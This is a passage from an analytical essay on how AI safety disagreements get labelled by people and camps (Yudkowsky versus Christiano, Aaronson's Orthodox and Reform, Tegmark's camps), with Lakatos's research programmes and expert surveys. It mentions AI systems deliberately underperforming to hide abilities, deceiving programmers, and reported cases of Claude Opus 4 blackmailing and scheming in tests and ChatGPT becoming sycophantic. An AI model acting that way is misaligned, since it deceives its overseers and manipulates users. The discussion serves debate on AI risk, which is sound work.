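Names also pick up unintended meanings. One reader suggested adding that Orthodox is "as usual" more politically conservative than Reform. He had some reasons to do with AI, but the "as usual" came from religion. The meaning of Aaronson's own label changed within six months. In slides for a talk, Aaronson (2023, *Reform AI Alignment*) used it for the advice to start where you can make progress, whatever you are worried about. He said this normally takes data or a clear mathematical theory, because you need something outside yourself to show you when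 you're wrong. A person could follow that advice and still hold most of the Orthodox opinions in the table.

Alexander's titles are less open to this complaint than Aaronson's denominations, because they state a subject after the two surnames. "Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds," for example, limits the disagreement to one question. The bundling starts when people use "Christiano's view" outside the post to mean everything he thinks.

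### The line between two people

A LessWrong reader replied to Aaronson that if his division described anything real, it was the old rift between Christiano and Yudkowsky, and that you could simply call it prosaic safety versus sharp-left-turn safety. "Sharp left turn", a term from MIRI's Nate Soares, means a point at which an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new areas but whatever made it behave well in training does not. Anyone who expects this will doubt safety methods that have only worked on weaker systems.

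These names are uglier than "Orthodox" and "Reform", but they are better because they describe what the two sides disagree about. They also make it obvious which opinions aren't part of that disagreement. The same reader pointed out that everyone in AI safety would like mainstream scientists to take the risk of extinction seriously, and that most people in the field are nervous about appealing to the general public, but neither opinion has much to do with left turns.

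Alexander and Aaronson may not be describing the same rift. Alexander's title puts Christiano at one end, but on the subject of mainstream science, Aaronson put him somewhere between the Orthodox and his own position, even though Christiano's views had not changed.

Aaronson had the same experience. A reader reminded him that in an earlier debate with the psychologist Steven Pinker he had seemed to defend the Orthodox side. He called this "the curse of the moderate". He has to insist to people who agree with Pinker that superhuman AI is a coherent idea and could arrive this century with enormous effects, and to people who agree with Yudkowsky that it wouldn't more or less automatically mean a sudden takeoff. His opinions are the same in both conversations, but anyone who judged his position by who he was arguing with would put him on a different side each time.

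Some views don't fall anywhere between the positions of two named people. In the exchange that Astral Codex Ten quotes, Yudkowsky talks about an "Eliezer-Hanson axis" and suggests that reality may again turn out to be further along it than he is. A participant in the LessWrong discussion thought this was misleading, because the success of deep learning was mostly at right angles to that axis and contradicted both men in different ways. Someone who only asks whether each new result favors Yudkowsky or Hanson would miss cases where neither of them predicted it.

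Yudkowsky doesn't reliably fit on the line either. A reviewer of the Christiano dispute divided researchers into "Prosers", who rely on experiments, and "Poets", who hope to solve problems on paper before they appear in real systems. The reviewer put Yudkowsky with the Poets, with a reservation. Yudkowsky objected that he didn't expect solutions on paper to work, and said humanity should stop and make people more intelligent before trying again.

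The most careful version of this complaint appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum. Its author accepted that opinions really do fall into two broad clusters, because people's views on different parts of the problem are correlated. The author worried that if one point in each cluster became the standard example, people would drift towards the nearer one. This could happen without any feeling of loyalty, because people tend to use whatever idea comes to mind most easily. Opinion would narrow in a young field that still has a lot to explore, and researchers would look for the truth between the two points when it might be somewhere else. The author gave no evidence that this has happened. The risk seems more serious for researchers, who might otherwise have had an idea of their own, than for most of Alexander's readers.

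Picking a standard example also affects whom critics answer. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) wanted to respond to people who say that the work of their company, Mechanize, will destroy the world. They complained that the AI safety community had no standard argument, only a "central figure", so they replied to Yudkowsky and Soares. That is a reasonable way to choose a single opponent, but even a perfect refutation of Yudkowsky would leave Christiano's own warnings about losing control of AI unanswered.

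### Asking for a winner

When Kokotajlo and Aaronson discussed the main danger, they gave numbers instead of comparing camps. Kokotajlo guessed that AI would enable bad people to destroy the world about a year before it could do so on its own initiative, and that they would have roughly a 5% chance of succeeding in that year. Aaronson guessed that the gap would last decades.

Most of their disagreement about which danger is greater could come from how long they expect this gap to last. If the 5% risk continued every year for 20 years, the total chance of somebody destroying the world would be about 64%. The risk wouldn't necessarily stay constant, but the calculation shows that Kokotajlo could agree with Aaronson about misuse without changing his mind about how treacherous an AI would be. The question "who is right, Orthodox or Reform?" is unhelpful here because a reader might expect a gap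 of about eight years, which is neither man's answer, and new evidence might change that estimate to seven.

A win for Reform doesn't necessarily mean good news either. Aaronson put the chance of human extinction in the next century at one in six or more, and thought AI would probably have played a part if it happened.

Alexander's verdict for Christiano in the takeoff debate has a similar problem. The forecast behind it had fallen by about four points after the debate. In the reader survey, the median answer rose from 5 to 7 on a scale from 1 (strongly Christiano) to 9 (strongly Yudkowsky), so the median reader ended up on Yudkowsky's side. Cotra's forecast would be even harder to score because, according to the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2026), most of her disputed assumptions turned out to be right, but her date in the 2050s no longer looks plausible.

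One writer in the discussion of *MIRI's communications strategy, with the public and with us* draws a different lesson from such disputes. MIRI's leaders put the chance of doom above 90%. Researchers such as Shah and Christiano have spent years on the same arguments and give much lower figures, though higher than those of most optimists who are newer to the subject. When intelligent people who know the arguments disagree this much, the writer concludes, the field probably doesn't know what it is talking about yet. This is good advice for an outsider, who would otherwise try to work out which of them to believe. But the writer needed the names to give it, because a list of arguments for and against would not have shown that people who knew them all still disagreed.

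### Picking a side

On LessWrong, Aaronson's harshest critic said that "Orthodox" and "Reform" were useful only for tribal warfare. "Orthodox" suggests something old and conformist, while "Reform" suggests repairing something defective. Aaronson had invented the two sides, named them and joined the one with the nicer name, all in the same post. The criticism describes the words fairly but is unfair to his intentions, as he was mostly joking and later said he hadn't argued that Reform was right.

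*Views on AI Aren't Binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) explains why this might matter, though it is about a different quarrel, between "AI ethics" and "AI safety". In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published a letter calling on AI laboratories to stop training their most advanced systems for at least six months. Some researchers who worked on the harms that AI was already causing complained that the letter gave too much attention to speculative ones. Bristow and colleagues argue that the two groups have more in common than their stereotypes suggest, and that pushing people into exclusive groups makes destructive conflict more likely. When opinions are mixed, there are more "surprising validators", who help each side understand the other by saying publicly that the other side is right about something. Any majority will also include some members of any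 minority. Both protections disappear when everybody has sorted themselves neatly into groups. The evidence comes from political conflicts, so it may apply less strongly to a small field in which many of the opponents know each other.

The physicist Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, later divided the AI safety community into two camps. In *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, Tegmark (2025) described a Camp A, which thinks superintelligence is inevitable and wants its own company or country to get there first and do it safely, and a Camp B, which thinks nobody should be racing. He used signatures to tell them apart. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all signed a 2023 statement about the risk of extinction. In 2025 he invited the heads of the leading American AI companies to sign a new statement calling for a ban on superintelligence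 until it was safe and the public wanted it, but none of them signed.

The comments showed that people withheld their signatures for different reasons. One person, apparently at OpenAI, wouldn't sign because nobody had agreed on a definition of superintelligence and a ban would probably drive the work into secrecy. Another would have signed the part about safety but distrusted public opinion, noting that seat belts and the smallpox vaccine had both been unpopular. Tegmark mentioned an employee of a top company who would have signed but feared it would hurt his career. That employee seems to belong in Camp B, but the other two are hard to place.

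Raemon, whose comment ends Alexander's takeoff post, thought the division was roughly real and worth keeping track of, but worried that describing the groups this way would make them more solid, and disliked the title. According to another comment, which put the objection more precisely, it is fine to tell people that there is a major disagreement and that it should affect what they do, but worse to ask them which side they are on. They will then think about the side instead of a particular belief, which they could drop without feeling they had betrayed anyone.

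This distinction also helps in judging Alexander. A title with "contra" in it is milder than Tegmark's because it names a disagreement without inviting the reader to join anything. A heading that announces a winner comes closer to doing so.

The discussion of Tegmark's post was a fairly good example of the problem. One person suggested adding a third group to the original two, for people who were unsure whether stopping the race or making AI safe was more realistic and wanted to support both. Another replied that this group was fake, and a long argument followed about whether its members were sincere. Sincerity matters when deciding whom to fund, but the argument didn't help settle whether anyone could build superintelligence safely during a race, which is what the third group was unsure about.

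*Plan 1 and Plan 2*, a reply to Tegmark, tried to avoid this by sorting the work instead of the people. Plan 1 is to get countries to agree to stop the race, and to build superintelligence safely later. Plan 2 is to make things go as well as possible if the race continues. Anyone can support both plans, while it is difficult to belong to two opposing camps. The author thought Plan 2 received so much more money that even people with more faith in it might do more good by funding Plan 1. Asking people to choose sides would make supporters of Plan 2 less likely to fund Plan 1, because the sincere ones would move closer to colleagues who just wanted to win the race and justified it with noble reasons.

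A commenter objected that the plans do get in each other's way. If hundreds of experts are working on Plan 2, companies that want to race can point to them and ask why these experts aren't demanding a halt if the danger is so great. This is a good objection. Changing the names did not remove the conflict, but it did turn it into something people could investigate, namely how much safety research reassures the public. The new framing still had some camps, because its author had divided Plan 2's supporters into "Type 2" and "Type 3" by motive, and commenters were soon arguing about who was which.

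### From one camp to two

Aaronson's defenders thought the critics had forgotten what outsiders believe at first. One of them, on the Effective Altruism Forum, compared his denominations to personality types. Many people assume that everybody else thinks more or less as they do, so learning that there are four types of people, or sixteen, is a big improvement for them, even if the types are crude. An outsider who believed that all AI safety researchers agreed would likewise learn from Aaronson that there were at least two camps. An insider would agree with each camp on some points and conclude that two was too few. The system does harm only if people learn it and then refuse to accept anything more complicated.

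Tegmark defended his camps similarly. He said that most people, including top decision-makers, thought you were either for AI or against it, and that they often asked him whether he was a "boomer or a doomer". His two camps within AI safety were meant to replace this even simpler division. One of his supporters added that the phrase "AI safety" had been hiding a disagreement, since it covered both people who wanted to prevent superintelligence and people who were trying to build it. If one of these policies would kill everyone, treating both groups as a single movement is dangerous. This seems right, and it is a problem for anyone who thinks the answer is to use fewer labels.

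A comment by one of Aaronson's readers shows that the defenders and the critics could both be correct. The reader had assumed that most people in the field were Orthodox and was relieved to learn that they weren't, which is the lesson the defenders hoped for. But in the same paragraph the reader took the other camp's side, calling the Orthodox "cavemen" and saying that they threatened civilisation about a hundred times more than AI did.

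*MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism* responds more calmly to Alexander's takeoff post, calling his summary "incredibly clear and informative". It describes the original debates as hard to decipher, partly because the participants often talked past each other, and aims to summarize other discussions in the series in a similar way.

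## The reply: names stand for research programmes

Yudkowsky uses the names himself, sometimes against his own side. In October 2021, during his published debates with Christiano, he posted a link as "an iota of evidence for Paul over Eliezer". Two weeks later he thought that EfficientZero, a program that learned to play Atari games, might be "straight-up falsifying Paul's view" of present-day AI. In both messages the names stand for ways of predicting what AI will do next, so Yudkowsky can count evidence against the one that carries his own name.

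Defenders can build a good argument on this. If you expect AI to improve gradually, you will expect several years in which AI systems resemble the dangerous ones closely enough to learn from, so you will think experiments are worthwhile. You will also expect several developers to have similar systems at any one time, so you won't plan for a single laboratory to rescue the world. Someone who expects a sudden leap will reject both conclusions. A reader who knows how these views connect can often guess what either man would think about a new question, which a list of separate claims would not allow.

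The philosopher Imre Lakatos called a lasting structure of this kind a research programme. Christiano does not describe his dispute with Yudkowsky in Lakatos's terms, so applying the idea to them is a reconstruction, and it fits badly in places.

### Lakatos and the missing planet

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016), Lakatos's theory of research programmes radically revised Karl Popper's account of what separates science from non-science. Popper wanted scientists to state in advance what would make them give up a theory. In *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, Lakatos (1968) replied that good scientists often refuse to give up a theory. He used to tell his students a story about this.

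An astronomer using Newton's laws finds a planet slightly off its predicted path. He keeps the laws and suggests that a small unknown planet is pulling on it, works out where this planet must be, and asks for a bigger telescope. When the telescope shows nothing, he suggests that a cloud of dust hides the planet, and sends a satellite to look for the cloud. When the satellite finds no cloud, he questions its instruments.

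Newton's laws are the hard core of this programme, and its supporters have decided not to blame them when a prediction fails. They freely change their guesses about planets, dust and instruments, which form a protective belt around the laws. A programme also contains advice about what to work on next. Newton began with a single point-like planet going round a fixed sun. He knew that this model was false and roughly how he would correct it later.

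Each of the astronomer's apparent excuses predicted something new that people could look for. Lakatos calls a programme progressive if every new version predicts more than the last and some of the new predictions come true, at least occasionally. He calls it degenerating if new versions only explain away old failures.

He also advised patience with young programmes. The chemist William Prout proposed in 1815 that the atomic weights of pure elements are whole numbers, and blamed the many exceptions on impure samples. In 1860 the chemist Stas concluded that the idea had no foundation. After 1910, Ernest Rutherford's school showed that some samples were mixtures that no chemical method could separate, so Prout's supporters had been right to suspect impurity.

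Lakatos names his programmes after people, calls his first section "Kuhn versus Popper", and describes the rivalry between programmes as a war with battles, defeats and comebacks. So a writer can use the vocabulary of contests and still think carefully about ideas. But Lakatos also found that he needed three labels for Popper. Popper0 was an imaginary author whom other philosophers had invented by simplifying the real one, Popper1 held a rather naive view, and Popper2 held a more sophisticated one. Lakatos argued that Thomas Kuhn had refuted Popper1 and overlooked Popper2.

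Christiano could do with similar numbering, to separate the gradualist who inherited Hanson's torch from the real forecaster, who was never so sure.

### The two programmes side by side

In June 2022, Yudkowsky published a long list of reasons for expecting AI to kill everyone. Christiano (2022) replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, listing 19 points of agreement and 27 of disagreement, most of them without supporting arguments. His list and passages that Barnett and colleagues quote from Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book give a fairly full picture of what each side assumes, predicts and recommends.

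| | Yudkowsky and MIRI | Christiano |
|---|---|---|
| Core assumption | Dangerous AI will differ so much from weaker AI that safety methods have to work on the first try, without a real test | Developers will train AI continuously as it improves, so each system will resemble the one before |
| Self-improvement | AI will improve itself extremely fast before it can help much with anything else | AI will get better at research bit by bit, and will help with alignment on the way |
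| What training produces | Alien goals that nobody can predict, much as evolution produced people who like ice cream | Uncertain, but people can steer training as they steer animal breeding, which evolution could not do |
| How disaster arrives | One failure, then rapid doom | Quite possibly an abrupt coup, but after weaker AIs have already transformed research or done great harm |
| Promising research | Little that exists now, and not much hope for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network | Small-scale models of alignment failures, interpretability, and large projects built out of small tasks |
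| Way out | A pivotal act, or more recently a halt until people have become more intelligent | Alignment research with AI's help, convincing demonstrations of the danger, and ordinary policy work |

Much of the left-hand column is Christiano's reading of Yudkowsky, which may be wrong in places. For example, Christiano accuses Yudkowsky of ignoring the possibility that an AI could practise safe tasks millions of times and then combine those skills to build nanotechnology. A commenter who agreed with nearly all of Christiano's list thought Yudkowsky instead meant that the safe tasks would either leave the AI too weak to build nanotechnology or give it a general intelligence that would kill you once you asked it to try.

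The entries in each column do support one another. Christiano expects that by the time AI can double the pace of AI research, it will also be able to greatly speed up alignment research. People would still have to judge the AI's proposals, but he thinks that in almost every field, checking an answer is much easier than finding one. Yudkowsky expects an AI capable of a pivotal act to also be very good at manipulating people, so he does not trust people to check its proposals. If he is right about manipulation, AI assistants would provide much less of the benefit Christiano expects.

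They also disagree about whether an AI would hide its abilities while it waited for a chance to act. Christiano argues that developers constantly train AI to do impressive things, which weeds out any AI that holds back. But a reviewer of his list pointed out that developers might train an AI on a subject with plenty of data and then use it on one with very little. The AI could fail on purpose at the second subject, where training had never tested it.

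### One disagreement underneath many

The reviewer who divided researchers into "Prosers" and "Poets" finds three main sources of the 27 disagreements: takeoff speeds, attitudes to prosaic alignment, and how people should argue about such things. The reviewer links takeoff speeds to eight of the disagreements, prosaic alignment to nine and the manner of arguing to eleven. Five disagreements appear twice, so the three sources cover 23 of the 27.

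The eight are good evidence for the defence. Christiano's faith in trial and error makes sense if takeoff is slow. If takeoff is fast enough, one developer builds transformative AI while nobody else is close, and whatever that AI does decides the future, so it is natural to ask what single act it should perform. Christiano calls the whole idea of such a "pivotal act" misguided, and if takeoff is slow, as he expects, it probably is.

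Another commenter had privately listed his disagreements with Yudkowsky before Christiano published his own, and found that the two lists had a lot in common. The overlap would be surprising if Christiano's objections were a random collection of one man's opinions.

The nine disagreements about prosaic alignment mostly concern particular methods. One method breaks a big task into steps so small that a person can check each one, which leaves the AI little room to deceive anybody. The reviewer doubts this can work for the most important tasks. You can check a formal proof line by line, but a long informal argument may require you to learn a new way of thinking before you can judge it, and you can't learn that from a fragment.

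Christiano also has some hope for AI that imitates human thought. The reviewer credits him with partial success because language models, which learn by imitating human text, have done well. But an imitator has to learn everything about how people write, including whether they spell "colour" with a "u", even if the user only wants a correct answer. An AI that aims directly at the answer should need fewer resources. Developers can train the imitator to do this with reinforcement learning, but then it no longer simply imitates people and loses the safety that imitation was supposed to provide.

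Lakatos would put both methods in the protective belt. If either fails, Christiano can try another, and he writes that most of the hopes he mentions are not part of his central plan.

The eleven disagreements about how to argue are a problem for the defence. They include complaints that Yudkowsky is overconfident, misunderstands how research progresses, and has no record of predictions or engineering projects that would justify trusting his intuition. Christiano points out that Yudkowsky wrongly expected physicists to be mistaken about the Higgs boson. These criticisms of Yudkowsky himself may be fair, but another researcher could hold every belief in the left-hand column of the table and deserve none of them. The reviewer, who leans towards Yudkowsky's side, shares some of the complaints and notes that Christiano's reactions to Yudkowsky's personal quirks influenced many details of the list.

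The review also shows that the two core assumptions are compatible. Christiano had earlier modelled AI progress as a hyperbola, a curve that rises smoothly but reaches infinity on a definite date. Ability *x* follows this curve if it grows at a rate of *kx*², so that an AI twice as able improves four times as fast. His answer to people who expected new inventions to cause sudden jumps was that a new method starts out worse than the old one, so ability is still continuous when the new method overtakes it.

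The reviewer's example combines these two ideas. Ordinary progress would take AI ability to infinity in 20 years. After ten years, ability has doubled and ten years remain. Then an AI designed for self-improvement, which used to be worse, catches up. If its *k* is ten times as large, the remaining time falls from ten years to one. Ability never jumps, and a slightly worse version always comes first, as Christiano says it will. But people lose nine of the ten years they were counting on, which is the kind of surprise Yudkowsky warns about.

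### Is either programme progressive?

Barnett and colleagues, who chose to answer Yudkowsky in particular, call his theory unfalsifiable because, they say, it makes predictions about superintelligence but none about the weaker systems that people can test. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a chatbot's friendliness is poor evidence about its goals, because its developers trained it until it acted friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office might also be planning to poison everyone, but you would want some specific reason to think so.

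On Lakatos's account, supporters of any programme protect its core, and Newton's did so with great success. The charge should instead be that Yudkowsky's programme has predicted nothing new and that its supporters have only reinterpreted events afterwards. Barnett and colleagues also make this criticism, writing that Yudkowsky and Soares anticipated neither language models nor how easily developers would get such capable models to behave in a friendly way. Christiano complains that Yudkowsky's predictions always seem to apply at some later point. He argues that if the last 20 years had confirmed Yudkowsky's intuitions, those intuitions should help Yudkowsky forecast better than people who lack them.

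Yudkowsky and Soares do offer evidence, such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 blackmailing people and scheming in tests, and a version of ChatGPT that became extremely sycophantic. Barnett and colleagues object that people also blackmail and flatter each other, so these cases suggest human motives rather than alien ones.

In 2022, Yudkowsky warned that AIs might change their behaviour to look aligned and deceive their programmers. Christiano agreed the danger was real but thought researchers could study it in advance, while Yudkowsky doubted that many such problems would show up early. Claude's scheming therefore supports a belief both share. It also slightly favours Christiano on the point where they differ, because researchers did see the problem early.

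Barnett and colleagues also attack the comparison with evolution. Natural selection can only change the genome, which contains nothing that a person learns in life. Training adjusts every connection in a network directly, so they think it gives developers much better control over the AI's goals. Christiano rejects the comparison too, but draws a far more cautious conclusion. He thinks breeding humans for friendliness would probably work across the present range of human behaviour but break down somewhere far beyond it. So the danger can remain even if part of Yudkowsky's argument is wrong, and readers who associate the danger only with him may not notice.

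Christiano's programme also has unfinished work. His group's best-known project, on eliciting latent knowledge, had no complete solution by the end of 2023, even by his own standards as the reviewer understood them. Lakatos would allow both men more time, since Prout's supporters needed about a century. But his judgements depend on hindsight, and nobody will be alive to make them if Yudkowsky is right about the first critical try.

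### Where the bundles come apart

Lakatos's scheme fits Christiano worst on the central assumption, which a research programme is supposed to treat as untouchable. In 2022 he gave his a one-in-three chance of being wrong. He also writes that his research concentrates on cases where almost everything goes badly for people. If so, the research would be worth doing even if his more hopeful forecasts were wrong. The reviewer's eight disagreements show that gradual takeoff and prosaic alignment really are connected, and defenders want names to preserve that connection, but Christiano's own work depends on it less than one would expect.

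His 19 agreements with Yudkowsky are also substantial. He agrees that AI has a good chance of deliberately and permanently taking power from humanity, and that people may not agree on the danger until AI already poses a serious risk every year. Once AI has a large impact, he expects the world to become unrecognisable within years, possibly months, rather than decades. In 2019 he thought it was 50–50 whether humanity would rise to such a challenge, and COVID made him less hopeful.

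The agreement extends to technical matters. Both men think that training an AI to earn a reward does not generally produce an AI that wants the reward, and that a sufficiently capable AI with almost any goal might perform well in training to keep its influence. Christiano adds that his group's report on latent knowledge describes at least ten difficulties as serious as the roughly 20 technical ones on Yudkowsky's list, and that about half of them are also on that list.

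One reader of the takeoff debates was confused about why the disagreement mattered, since both men seemed to agree that alignment was hard and that AI companies should be much more careful, and to differ mainly about what the world would look like shortly before the end. This understates the disagreement a little, because it affects which research is worth doing, but it is a reasonable reaction to a title with "contra" in it. Another reader found Christiano's list useful for people who had got the impression from social media that a single united "safety" camp was arguing with the optimists. Both readers benefited from seeing the agreements and disagreements in the same place, which they couldn't have learned from the surnames alone.

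Some of the researchers grouped under MIRI's name also disagree with each other. In the discussion of the 2021 debates, one researcher complained that hardly anyone except Yudkowsky and a core group at MIRI thought prosaic alignment was impossible. He listed Evan Hubinger, who then worked at MIRI, among those who thought it could be done. Others replied that Yudkowsky had never called it impossible, but had said people would almost certainly fail to do it in time. One of them added that it was strange to criticise Yudkowsky's position by citing the work of MIRI's employees. It would be strange only if "MIRI" and "Yudkowsky" stood for the same views, as many readers assume.

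In the same discussion, people attached different questions to the same names. The researcher compared Yudkowsky to the founder of cancer research insisting that no biological experiment could ever cure cancer. Someone replied that Yudkowsky was more like a person worried about ageing whom others kept offering radiotherapy. In the first comparison the two sides disagree about how to treat a disease, while in the second they disagree about which disease the patient has.

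Readers most often confuse takeoff speed with timelines. "Slow takeoff" means that change is gradual once AI becomes powerful, while a "timeline" is how long it takes to get there. In 2022 Christiano expected both a slow takeoff and fairly long timelines, so readers who heard his name could easily assume that the two went together. One reader took his whole list to be gradualist until Christiano explained in the comments that he expected a long wait followed by quick change. Christiano put the chance that AI would have a large impact on the world by 2040 at about 40%.

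The reviewer of his list thought a fairly fast takeoff was plausible but expected a longer wait than either Christiano or Yudkowsky, believing that today's AI lacks several important ingredients of human thought. Each ingredient would take time to find and would then cause a spurt of progress. Another commenter expected gradual improvement until AI could do research by itself, followed by a leap to superintelligence within months. He argued that hardware and investment grow slowly, which keeps progress steady at first, but that an AI that can do research thinks much faster than people. The labels "Christiano's view" and "Yudkowsky's view" each fit only half of his opinion, so neither is much help. Readers who scored themselves on both sides of Aaronson's list had the same difficulty.

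### Do experts' opinions cluster?

If names stand for programmes, people who hold one belief on the list should tend to hold the others. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning or AI safety, about 10% of those he had emailed. He asked how strongly they agreed with nine statements and found two clusters of beliefs. People who thought future AIs would be tools without goals also tended to think that we could simply switch them off and that the risks were overstated. Those who expected AIs to develop a drive for self-preservation tended to think that researchers should worry about catastrophe.

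This is evidence that opinions about AI cluster, but only loosely. Field drew a link between two beliefs whenever their correlation was at least 0.25. A correlation of 0.25 means one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. Some opinions also cut across the clusters. About 77% of the sample agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and the belief that some AIs may deserve moral consideration was largely unrelated to either cluster.

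He also had participants read a short passage about AI and found that their opinions hardly changed. He took this as a sign of stable worldviews. That may be right, but a brief reading in the middle of a ten-minute survey is a weak test of stability.

The survey does not test Yudkowsky against Christiano, because both would clearly belong to the second cluster. Safety researchers made up only 9.3% of the sample, or about ten people. They were much firmer than the academics in rejecting the idea that we can always switch AIs off, giving it an average rating of 1.3 out of 5, against the academics' 2.9. So there is better evidence for a division between people who worry about AI and people who don't than for one among those who worry.

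*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) combines the two divisions in a single scale. It cites Field's two camps and lists experts by their probability of doom, with Yann LeCun at 0%, Christiano and Geoffrey Hinton at about 50% and Yudkowsky at almost 100%. This is convenient for choosing scenarios for an economic model, but readers learn even less about a research programme from a number than from a name. The paper's formula calculates the total from four separate probabilities, so two people could agree on 50% and disagree about all four.

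Interviews get closer to the dispute between the two programmes. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), published by the research organisation FAR.AI, is based on interviews with 17 safety experts in 2023 and early 2024. The interviewer concluded that the field was more split on many important questions than an outsider might infer. Four of the experts thought a very fast takeoff was likely, one thought it was unlikely, and the rest did not say. Cotra and the researcher David Krueger both described the point at which AI can do AI research as a critical threshold. Christiano rejects that view in his fourth disagreement with Yudkowsky. Cotra mostly took Christiano's side in the 2021 debates, so anyone who grouped her with him would have predicted her answer wrongly. Nobody from MIRI was available for an interview, so the sample omits one of the two programmes.

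In February 2026, the organisers of a meeting for leaders in the field asked participants for forecasts, and 59 agreed to publish their answers. Their estimates of the chance that humanity would go extinct or permanently lose power before 2100 ran from 5% to 95%. People who expected human-level AI sooner gave somewhat higher estimates, but the correlation was only −0.25. Timelines seemed to matter more for priorities. Those who expected such AI by 2032 tended to want more work on preventing AI takeover, while those who expected it later tended to want less. One critic thought the invitees represented perhaps 30% of thinking on the subject, so views across the whole field may vary even more.

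Alignment researchers are not very good at guessing what their colleagues believe. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) surveyed about 125 of them for *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*. The companion article, *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, reports that they mostly doubted alignment work would do much to speed up AI development, but expected other alignment researchers to be more worried about this. If people in the field misjudge their colleagues' opinions like this, outsiders who reason from a label will probably do worse.

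### "OpenAI" as a named position

A company's views can change because its staff change, as well as because people change their minds. Christiano had already left OpenAI when Filan (2021) interviewed him for a podcast, while Ngo still worked there when he debated Yudkowsky that autumn. For a few years, "OpenAI" could have referred to two of Yudkowsky's main opponents, as well as to colleagues who thought little about alignment.

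Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, ran into this problem when he surveyed people working on long-term AI risk (Bensinger, 2021, *"Existential risk from AI" survey results*). He sent the survey to researchers at several organisations, and had to contact people who had recently left OpenAI as a separate group. He coloured the points on his chart by employer, but warned that the 44 responses were individual views, not any organisation's position. Years earlier, he had predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at OpenAI, MIRI and three other organisations would see more than a 10% chance of technical safety failures permanently ruining much of the future. Only 11 of the 19 respondents who fitted that description gave such an answer. He blamed this partly on changes in the field since then, but also doubted that the prediction had been right when he made it.

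The best argument for treating "OpenAI" as the name of a position is that a company can keep its habits when its staff change. Barnett and colleagues describe one such habit, writing that from GPT-1 to GPT-5 OpenAI made its models far more controllable by releasing them, watching for problems and patching them, without finding a key solution to alignment. They think people made cars and planes safe in the same way.

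It sounds like Christiano's programme, since he too expects researchers to learn from trial and error. But he agrees with Yudkowsky that a company can build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so the market won't force anyone to solve alignment until it is too late. A company could patch its products for years and never work on the problems Christiano considers most important.

Christiano's return in 2026 as a member of the OpenAI Foundation's board makes the label more confusing, because readers might conclude that OpenAI now shares his view of the danger or that he now shares OpenAI's. His appointment is not evidence of either, since boards often include people who disagree with management.

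The critic thought most guests came from one circle. In a discussion of the February 2026 survey, one participant listed several groups that think about these risks differently from that circle. He named a MIRI group and an Anthropic group, but no OpenAI group. He said only that people at Anthropic were more favourable to racing than the circle was, not that they had a coherent worldview. MIRI more plausibly has one, at least since its president and its co-founder set out a shared argument in their 2025 book. A post that set MIRI against OpenAI would compare a theory with a company's way of working, and evidence against one would not necessarily support the other.

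## Whether technical cruxes can replace the names

Bloggers can replace the names with cruxes only if somebody knows what the cruxes are. In autumn 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano spent several long sessions trying to find theirs, with help from colleagues, and they were better placed to find them than any blogger.

### Looking for the disagreement

In early November they argued about EfficientZero, the Atari program that Yudkowsky thought might falsify Christiano's view of present-day AI. It had learned from 100,000 frames, about two hours of play. MuZero, an earlier DeepMind program, had needed 20 billion, and a more efficient version that replayed past frames had used 200 million.

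Shah read on the paper's front page that the program was 170% to 180% better than the previous best, and did not think this was a huge leap. He was a little more impressed when he realised that this meant 2.7 or 2.8 times the score. Yudkowsky said that instead of comparing scores, they should ask how much more data the previous best program would have needed to reach the same level. Christiano agreed, so they quickly settled what to measure. Gwern guessed that it would have needed about four times as much data.

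They still disagreed about what the number meant. Christiano thought progress on this benchmark might have been fourfold one year, twofold the next and now fourfold again, and he did not find that mind-blowing. MuZero had never held the record for learning from so little data; a small academic group did, and few people had been trying to beat it. If DeepMind had tried hard in 2020 and failed, he might have given a new project of similar size a 10–20% chance of making big progress, so its success would have counted against his view without refuting it. Yudkowsky asked whether Christiano's view had to "defy or excuse" the result. Christiano said it had to do neither, because he claimed only that big jumps become less likely as more people work on a problem.

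This is a disagreement about how to keep score. Suppose Christiano gives a jump like this a 10% chance on any benchmark in a given year, and Yudkowsky gives it 30%. One jump then triples the odds in Yudkowsky's favour. Each benchmark without a jump shifts the odds back by a factor of 0.9/0.7, or about 1.29, so five of them more than cancel the jump. People rarely post links to benchmarks that did roughly what everyone expected, so a debate conducted through striking examples will tend to make whoever expects surprises look more accurate than they are.

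Yudkowsky then asked a better question, which was whether Christiano's view depended on world-changing AI coming out of crowded, profitable research rather than an area that hardly anyone had worked on. Christiano said it definitely depended on something like that. He expected whatever led to such an AI to have more work behind it than language models had in 2021. He said he would have been "actually for real surprised" if the Atari paper had turned out to be crucial to making robots work.

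So they did find a crux, at least for Christiano, and it can be stated without naming either man. Using it was harder, because it depended on how crowded a field was and neither of them had the figures. When Yudkowsky asked how surprised Christiano would be if a company came out of nowhere in 2022 with really good machine translation, Christiano replied that he would first have to find out how much Google worked on translation and how much money it made from it.

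An argument about Go in September had gone much the same way. Christiano first put DeepMind's programs about five or six years ahead of schedule. He then reworked the estimate using Elo ratings, which measure playing strength, and raised it to about ten. The correction favoured Yudkowsky, and Christiano conceded that the new figure was "just a lot bigger than 5", but he did not change his mind about takeoff. He thought that surprising innovations usually start small and have big effects only after growing into industries, whereas Yudkowsky compared AI to the first aeroplane and the atomic bomb. They agreed that "innovation" versus "industry" was a fair description of their difference, and it would have made a more informative title than their surnames.

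Christiano also said that his basic reason for finding alignment frightening had almost nothing to do with takeoff speed. Takeoff speed may be a crux for what researchers should work on but not for whether they should worry.

### Two hundred hours

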